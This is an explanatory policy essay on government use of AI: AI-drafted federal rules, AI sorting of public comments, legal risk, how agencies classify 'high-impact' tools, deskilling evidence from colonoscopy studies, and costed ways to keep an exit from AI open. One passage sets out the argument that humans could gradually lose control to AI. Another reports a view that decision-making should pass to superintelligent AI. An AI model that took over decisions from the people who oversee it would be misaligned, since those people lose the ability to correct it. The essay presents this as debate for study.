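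The presenter asked the audience for a topic and had Gemini produce what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part companies must obey. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, according to an employee briefed on it.

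Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to do the same at other agencies, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing.

An earlier presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, called for using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A DOGE associate built SweetREX, a tool meant to help carry out the order that requires ten repeals for each new rule, and pitched it to the housing department. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes such tools, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used SweetREX.

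### When checking takes longer than writing

Faster drafting doesn't make checking faster. Suppose an office has ten rule writers who each work 50 weeks a year, or 500 weeks in total. If a rule takes eight weeks to write and two to check, the office completes 50 a year. Suppose Gemini then writes the drafts almost instantly, but checking takes four weeks because nobody there worked through the problem while writing. The office can now complete 125 rules a year, two and a half times as many.

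If its leaders then ask for 250 rules, each rule gets two weeks of checking instead of the four it needs. The staff can check less carefully, miss the target or use a second AI system to do some of the checking. An office that still wrote its 50 rules without AI would look very slow, even if no policy required it to use AI.

Staff cuts add to this pressure. The Transportation Department lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office. Experts at a July 2025 event covered by Government Executive (2025) said agencies needed people with the skills to use AI well while many technology staff were leaving. One also worried that officials would rely on an AI's answer merely because it sounded confident.

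Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, expects agencies to keep using AI after this administration ends, because the next one may have a lot to do and even fewer staff. He sees good uses for it, such as explaining technical literature, finding a proposal's weaknesses by arguing against it, and improving the prose. He compares the risks to those of delegating work to junior staff, which agencies have always had to manage.

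Ascher's test for a task is whether checking the result takes less effort than doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can read one judgment and check whether AI has described it correctly, but she can't easily confirm an AI system's conclusion that a rule agrees with every relevant judgment, because she would have to find them all herself.

The claim that offices will be unable to keep up without AI is so far only an argument. ProPublica documented the targets and the loss of staff, but not an office that had fallen behind because it wrote its rules without AI. Zerzan's 30 days was a goal, and the department may never have met it.

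### Sorting the public's comments

Public comments could create the same pressure. A proposal can attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments. If an agency receives 100,000 and a reader spends two minutes on each, reading them all takes more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. Officials can group the identical letters that campaigns have long collected, but AI can word each supporter's letter differently. If this led to a million distinct comments, one person would need more than eighteen years to read them.

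Agencies have used AI to categorise comments for years. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes two newer tools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each comment as for, against or neutral on a proposal. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

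An agency must answer the significant points in the comments however many people raised them, so a count of objections is of limited use. A court vacated the SEC's buyback rule partly because the agency had not considered three analyses that business groups suggested.

A very accurate tool can still miss a comment that raises a point the agency has to answer. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 comments raise such points and the tool finds 49 of them. If staff check the tool by reading 2,000 randomly chosen comments, which would take about 67 hours, they have a 2% chance of reading the one it missed.

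Ascher suggests better checks. An agency could run the tool on an old set of comments and compare the results with what its staff found at the time. For a new proposal, staff could pick out comments they already consider important, such as a long submission from an affected industry, and see whether the tool's summary covers them. If no practical check is good enough, he thinks the agency may have to do without the tool. With a million comments, that could mean hiring more readers or taking much longer.

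The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has argued that AI could distort officials' perception of what the public wants, though this argument doesn't establish how many comments people now write with AI. Some of those comments may also be useful, for instance if AI helps the owner of a small trucking firm explain a problem she would otherwise have left to the industry's lawyers. The National Academy of Public Administration published a similar case for AI, arguing that machine-readable rules could help people find and comment on the parts that matter to them.

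### Could a court strike down an AI-drafted rule?

Judges already strike down rules for missing or contradictory analysis, and AI gives challengers new arguments. Ascher (2026) distinguished two kinds of legal risk in a February article, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

One risk comes from mistakes in the published text. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. Language models sometimes invent facts, and they tend to accept the premises in a user's instructions. A draft built on a false premise may read well and still fail in court. A court would also set aside a rule written by people for the same mistakes, so an agency can reduce this risk with careful checking.

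The other risk is that officials leave the thinking to AI. Agencies must consider the relevant factors and respond to comments, and they may not settle the main issues in advance. Ascher argues that an official who merely proofreads an AI draft may not have met these duties. A court that agreed could strike down even a rule with no errors. He calls such arguments reasonable but "untested". In August 2026, the former officials in Bloomberg's report were still warning about what courts might do.

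A university expert quoted in the same report said that people generally cannot tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions, which makes it harder to show that an agency reasoned its way to a decision. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, likewise say that greater efficiency may come with less transparency. But an agency doesn't have to explain how its software produced a sentence if officials have checked the evidence and can defend the reasoning as their own. An opaque model is a bigger problem when it supplies part of the decision's substance, such as an emission limit or a judgement about which comments matter.

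A challenger who wants to argue that officials did no thinking of their own also needs evidence of how they worked. Ascher recommends that reviewers inside an agency see the prompts behind a draft, which would show whether someone had asked for a particular conclusion. Outsiders may find it harder to get those prompts. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that National Archives guidance lets agencies exempt AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. If an official put her prompts for a draft in that category, a court might never see them. The legal organisation Democracy Forward has sued four agencies for documents about the use of AI in repealing regulations.

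These legal risks work against the pressure to use AI. An agency that has lost a rule in court over a careless AI draft has to start over, which takes far more time than the draft saved. Public Citizen wants to keep AI out of federal rulemaking altogether, a position Skerry (2026) set out in May. A ban would prevent rubber-stamping, but it would also rule out the uses Ascher considers safe and helpful.

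### Restrictions that depend on a definition

The memorandum that promotes AI in federal agencies also restricts it. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test a system before they deploy it, assess its effects in writing, train its operators and monitor its performance. They must also give people affected a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

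An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The more an agency depends on a system, the easier that will be to claim. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person who never got a human review can't sue merely because the agency ignored the memorandum.

Most of the protection depends on whether an agency classifies a use of AI as high-impact. The term covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Under the memorandum, certain uses count as high-impact by default, including screening applicants for federal jobs, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular tool does not. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside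 the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026).

A low official count of risky systems is weak evidence that agencies rarely use them. California's state government reported no high-risk systems in 2025 and six in 2026. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) found that the six included systems that the state had failed to report in 2025.

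### Who decides at Homeland Security?

The Department of Homeland Security has said that several of its tools are not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that tools in their categories are. It argues that it does not rely fully on the AI because a person reviews the output. Emily Froude, a research analyst at Democracy Forward, disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). Democracy Forward is the group suing for records on AI and deregulation.

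Froude's clearest example is a surveillance tower on the border. The system checks camera images for moving objects that are probably people and alerts border agents. The department argues in its inventory that the AI only signals when something it has learned to recognise is in view. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers.

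The memorandum's wording gives each side some support. A footnote allows that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for the decision. But the definition requires only that AI be "a" principal basis, not the only one, and the memorandum states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Showing that officials don't rely fully on a tool therefore doesn't settle whether its use is high-impact, because a tool could supply half the reasons for a decision and still be a principal basis for it.

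Much of the disagreement is about whether to look at the decision to respond to an alert or the decision to arrest someone. An agent who reaches the spot can see whether the tower has detected a migrant, a rancher or a cow, and she decides whether to arrest anyone. The tower's alert may be only a small part of that decision, but it was the main reason she went there. If the system raises false alarms more often along one road, people who live there will meet armed agents more often, and an agent can't correct the mistake until the encounter has begun.

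Froude also argues more broadly that people can't review an AI's output independently because they can't forget it once they have seen it. This shows that the output may influence a decision, but not that it is a principal basis for it. The evidence from criminal courts is mixed. Recommendations changed many bail decisions in Kentucky, but in Dane County the judge's decisions were much the same with and without the score.

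The department could measure the influence of some tools in the same way. For a program that ranks people for investigation, it could hide the ranking from officials in a random half of cases and compare their choices with those in the other half. If officials chose much the same people either way, the claim that a human decides would be well supported. If their choices followed the ranking only when they could see it, the ranking would look much more like a principal basis for their decisions.

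Until someone runs such a test, the department classifies its own tools, and that classification determines whether the safeguards apply. Britain's Article 22C has a similar problem, because its safeguards depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

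## Whether dependence on AI will be harder to undo than earlier tools

An office can measure how much an AI system influences its decisions only if some of its staff can still decide cases without it. Staff who used earlier tools could usually still work without them. A New Jersey judge who lost access to the pretrial score, for example, would still know how to run a bail hearing. The argument that AI will be harder to give up rests on four differences: it covers many tasks at once, it replaces the skills people would need to work without it, few companies supply it, and it changes faster than anyone can test it.

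### How AI differs from a score

A credit score only estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt, whereas a general AI model can summarise an applicant's evidence, draft the decision, check the draft and answer the complaint. If an office uses one model for all of these tasks, staff who might have noticed its mistakes in one task come to depend on it in the next. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to work out when and how to apply it, with AI systems, which increasingly work that out as well.

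An office that uses AI for many tasks can still give up one use at a time. It can keep AI for letters, for example, and take it out of eligibility decisions. That may be easier than replacing the FICO score, which insurers and investors also relied on.

The concentration of suppliers is a more practical obstacle. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, points out that advanced chips, data centres and large models are expensive and come from a few places. An agency that changes its cloud provider may have to rewrite programs, move large datasets, replace its login and monitoring services, rebuild models it has adapted and retrain staff. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment to a technology. An alternative counts only if it is feasible technically, contractually and organisationally. A benefits agency that is legally free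 to leave its supplier has little retained option value if the move would stop payments for two months.

Still, American mortgage lenders depended on a single company's score for about thirty years, whereas buyers of AI can choose among several developers. Buyers can also switch models fairly easily if their programs use ordinary text, because they can send the same cases to a rival model and compare the answers. But an office that switches suppliers still depends on AI, just as mortgage lenders still had to deliver a score after VantageScore gave them a second source.

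Testing is slow compared with how quickly developers replace their models. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway of software that marks possible growths on a doctor's screen. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and the results appeared a year later. A supplier that replaced its model every six months would release seven versions during a trial of that length.

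If the contract allows it, a buyer could keep using the version that researchers tested, but would miss later improvements. The buyer could also run a fixed set of old cases through each new version, which is much quicker than a trial but doesn't show how staff will respond to the new model's advice.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make the most far-reaching argument that dependence on AI could become permanent. They expect people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and government by handing over one function after another for sensible reasons, not because AI systems seize power.

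The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need those people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse a bad order. If AI does most of this work, people lose much of this source of influence, even if they keep the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers. The comparison is partly persuasive, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a country's existing institutions must matter too.

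They then argue that competition will push everyone in the same direction, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and a cautious state will lose power to its rivals. Courts and benefits offices face less of this pressure because no competitor can take their cases, but staff cuts can add similar pressure, as happened at the US Department of Transportation.

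Expectations can speed up the change. Once firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in it, even if AI can't yet do the work well. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau made a similar prediction about radiologists.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their profits from AI to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This could make it harder for voters to recognize the problem and get the government to step in. If the government does tax AI companies and uses the money to support citizens, citizens become more dependent on a state that has less need of them. The tobacco example is also evidence against the argument about company influence, because many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking over the industry's objections.

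Finally, they doubt that limits on AI will hold. Requiring human oversight means giving up some of the value AI could provide, and the more value is lost, the stronger the incentive to get around the requirement. They expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", and conclude that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against technologies that threaten them, and their resistance can slow a trend or reverse it. American teachers' unions did this with test-based scores. But they had one clear target, whereas AI may enter an office through dozens of changes that each seem too small to campaign against. Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI's future, so the objection widens the range of possible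 outcomes but doesn't show that giving up AI will be easy.

Kulveit and colleagues make their case by argument and do not measure how far the process has gone. They believe intervention is still possible but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Researchers have tested some parts of the argument more directly than others, and the best evidence is about whether people lose skills.

### What happened to colonoscopy doctors

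In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help find them, but only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

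The Norwegian trial addressed a different question, which matters more for reversibility. Its 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, across a total of 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days between its use | After AI's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |
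| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |

The Polish figures count examinations that found an adenoma or cancer, and the Norwegian ones count those that found any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the countries' rates are not directly comparable.

The fall in the Polish study was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But they found no fall in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, or explain clearly how patients came to have an examination without AI.

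The doctors were also busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. An old habit would probably be easier to recover than a lost skill.

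The Norwegian results give some support to that idea. Neither group did significantly worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

However, the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

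A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths that matter little. The study was observational, so undetected differences between patients could also explain the gap. If the letter is right, the usual detection rate is a poor measure of both the tool's value and the doctors' skill.

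There is little direct evidence of doctors losing skill to AI elsewhere in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, searched for studies of doctors' performance after exposure to AI and found such evidence only in the Polish study.

### People who never learn the skill

People can also forget skills when they rely on earlier tools. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an ordinary automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

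AI may have a larger effect on people who are still learning. The same article reports a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The engineers with AI did especially badly on questions about finding errors, a skill they would need to check an AI system's code.

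The effect of AI on skill depends partly on how the tool works. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that could give them answers, and others with an AI tutor that made them work through the problem. Practice scores rose 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never used it, while the tutor group did no worse. Tsipursky also cites evidence that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

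These studies measured short periods of use, so they can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI for years. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, calls AI's effect on trainees' later unaided work the priority question for research.

The answer will matter a lot for institutions because staff turn over. Suppose an office replaces 10% of its staff each year and trains newcomers only with AI. After seven years, fewer than half of its staff will have learned to do the work without it, even if the older staff have forgotten nothing. Unlike the experienced Norwegian doctors, who could go back to their former way of working, these newcomers would have to learn to work without AI for the first time.

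### The case for relying on AI

If AI makes better decisions than people, an office that declines to use it harms the people it serves. The law professor Cary Coglianese has long argued that governments should take this possibility seriously. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai object that critics compare automated systems with an ideal official, when real officials get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to compare each system with the people who do the job now, and to use it where it would be demonstrably better.

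Colonoscopy shows what patients might lose if hospitals decline AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, or 80 more patients in every 1,000. A hospital might gain that much on days with AI but lose six percentage points on days without it, as in Poland. If it had AI on nine days out of ten, it would still find adenomas in 66 more patients per 1,000 than before it adopted AI. Skill loss on this scale is a reason to prepare for days without AI rather than to refuse it.

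But the benefit may not appear everywhere. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a review of 48 trials, the brand of software used in Norway raised adenoma detection by 15%. Yet the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it in their routine work. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on such software in 2025 because the evidence about cancer cases and deaths was too uncertain. This leaves doctors freer to work without the software than obstetricians were once hospitals made fetal monitoring standard.

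People who give up a tool therefore lose the benefits it provided, and no safeguard should try to eliminate that loss. They also face problems that dependence created, such as forgotten skills, data that a new supplier can't read, and rules that mention only the old tool. An institution can reduce these problems while it goes on using AI.

AI can also help people challenge institutions. It can explain an official letter, translate it and draft an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that AI can make expertise more available. But a good appeal achieves little if nobody at the institution understands the decision well enough to reconsider it. Yao calls it "capacity dissolution" when an institution keeps producing good-looking work while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair it.

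Leaders of AI companies have argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

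All three men run or help run companies that sell AI, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees this question. Amodei's distinction also leaves out a large middle ground. A system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit completes a task, but if officials can rarely reject its advice, it also helps govern.

### Measures that keep an exit open

If a requirement has an expiry date, people who want to keep it must justify it again. Many American states have "sunset" laws, under which certain agencies close unless legislators renew them. Colorado passed the first in 1976. Zhou's unit at Stanford did something similar on a small scale with AI for colonoscopy. It tried a system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and did not continue.

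That decision was easy because the doctors could still work as before. If an office had used AI for ten years, its managers might renew the requirement only because they had no alternative. A renewal would mean more if it depended on a new comparison with cases that staff had decided without AI. Nobody appears to have tested such a renewal clause on a required AI analysis.

The comparison requires people who can still do the work. Aviation has long faced this problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In medicine, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. This advice is not the result of a trial, and the Polish study gives reason for caution. The doctors there regularly worked without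 AI and still found fewer adenomas on those days. An office should therefore check how well staff do in practice sessions, rather than assume that holding the sessions is enough.

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Few companies seem to be looking for one. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 70 senior executives, in which half said that critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only one firm in ten had a plan. The survey recorded executives' impressions and did not test anyone's ability.

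Staff do not need to preserve every skill. Few people miss calculating with logarithm tables, as Yao remarks, but a doctor still has to notice when a computed number makes no sense for the patient. Similarly, a caseworker might practise weighing conflicting evidence and leave the arithmetic to the computer.

Contracts can protect the technical side of an exit. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers and take their data. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to include protections against lock-in when they buy AI. Such terms give little assurance until someone has used them. Once a year, an office could ask a second supplier to load a copy of its data and process a hundred old cases, which would expose missing files or incompatible formats before an emergency. Tran finds that published national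 indicators largely do not measure whether institutions could leave.

Good records also help when staff take a tool out of use, because they need to know which rule it applied and what its output meant. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes turns this into ten questions and tests them on the format that online platforms already use under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to submit to a public database their reasons for restricting posts or accounts.

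The database's format fully covers four of the ten questions, partly covers two and leaves out four, including how to challenge the decision. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Only two addressed any of the four missing questions in their free text, and 18 had no free text about why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked.

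In a separate test with invented records, an automatic check accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were blank. A compulsory record can therefore be as empty as the "N/A" that the *Baker* judge entered, so someone has to read a sample of the records.

Lawmakers can also require an answer to a question without naming the tool used to reach it. A bail law could tell judges to explain how likely a defendant is to miss court, and let them use a score, an interview or both. Congress took this approach when it removed credit ratings from federal rules, and so did the Supreme Court in *Michigan v. EPA*. Bond funds still faced practical pressure to use ratings, but neutral wording takes almost no effort and lets an office change tools without waiting for the legislature.

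### A reserve of ten caseworkers

Trained staff are the most expensive of these measures. The following example of an office with 100 caseworkers, in which every figure is assumed, illustrates when trained staff would be worth the money.

A caseworker costs $80,000 a year for 200 working days, or $400 a day, and decides ten cases a day with AI but five without it. The office has ten of its caseworkers each work 40 days a year without AI. Over those 400 days, they decide 2,000 cases instead of 4,000. Deciding the other 2,000 with AI would take 200 days of work and cost $80,000. Training and supervision add $20,000, so keeping this reserve of caseworkers costs $100,000 a year, a little over 1% of what the office spends on caseworkers.

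Suppose the office has to stop using AI, perhaps because a court rules against the system. If nobody remembers the manual work, outside trainers need 60 days to teach it to all 100 people. If the office has kept its reserve of ten people who know the work, they can teach the other 90 in 20 days.

| | With the reserve | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of practice each year | $100,000 | $0 |
| Staff time for retraining | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
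| Outside trainers and new manuals | $0 | $0.6 million |
| Total cost of retraining | $0.8 million | $3.0 million |

The reserve saves $2.2 million if the office has to stop using AI, so it pays for itself if the chance of that is above about 4.5% a year, or once in 22 years. It would also shorten retraining by 40 days, which would keep 40,000 cases out of the backlog, since the office receives 1,000 a day. If each of those delays cost an applicant $50, counting that cost would lower the threshold to about 2.4%. If the office could switch to another AI model, it would need manual work less often, and the reserve might not be worth its cost.

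The practice days could also show how much the AI changes the office's decisions, if the office picks the 2,000 manual cases at random and compares them with the rest. But deciding cases without AI might harm some applicants. If caseworkers make mistakes in 5% of cases without AI and 3% with it, 40 more people a year would receive a wrong decision. The office could prevent many of these errors by having caseworkers record their own decision first, then run the AI and review any disagreement before sending the letter.

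A reserve of ten people would make it possible for the office to stop using AI, but they could decide only 50 of its 1,000 cases a day, which might cover the most urgent. Even after everyone had retrained, the office would decide half as many cases as it did with AI. It would then have to hire another 100 caseworkers, at a total cost of $8 million a year, or let the queue grow.
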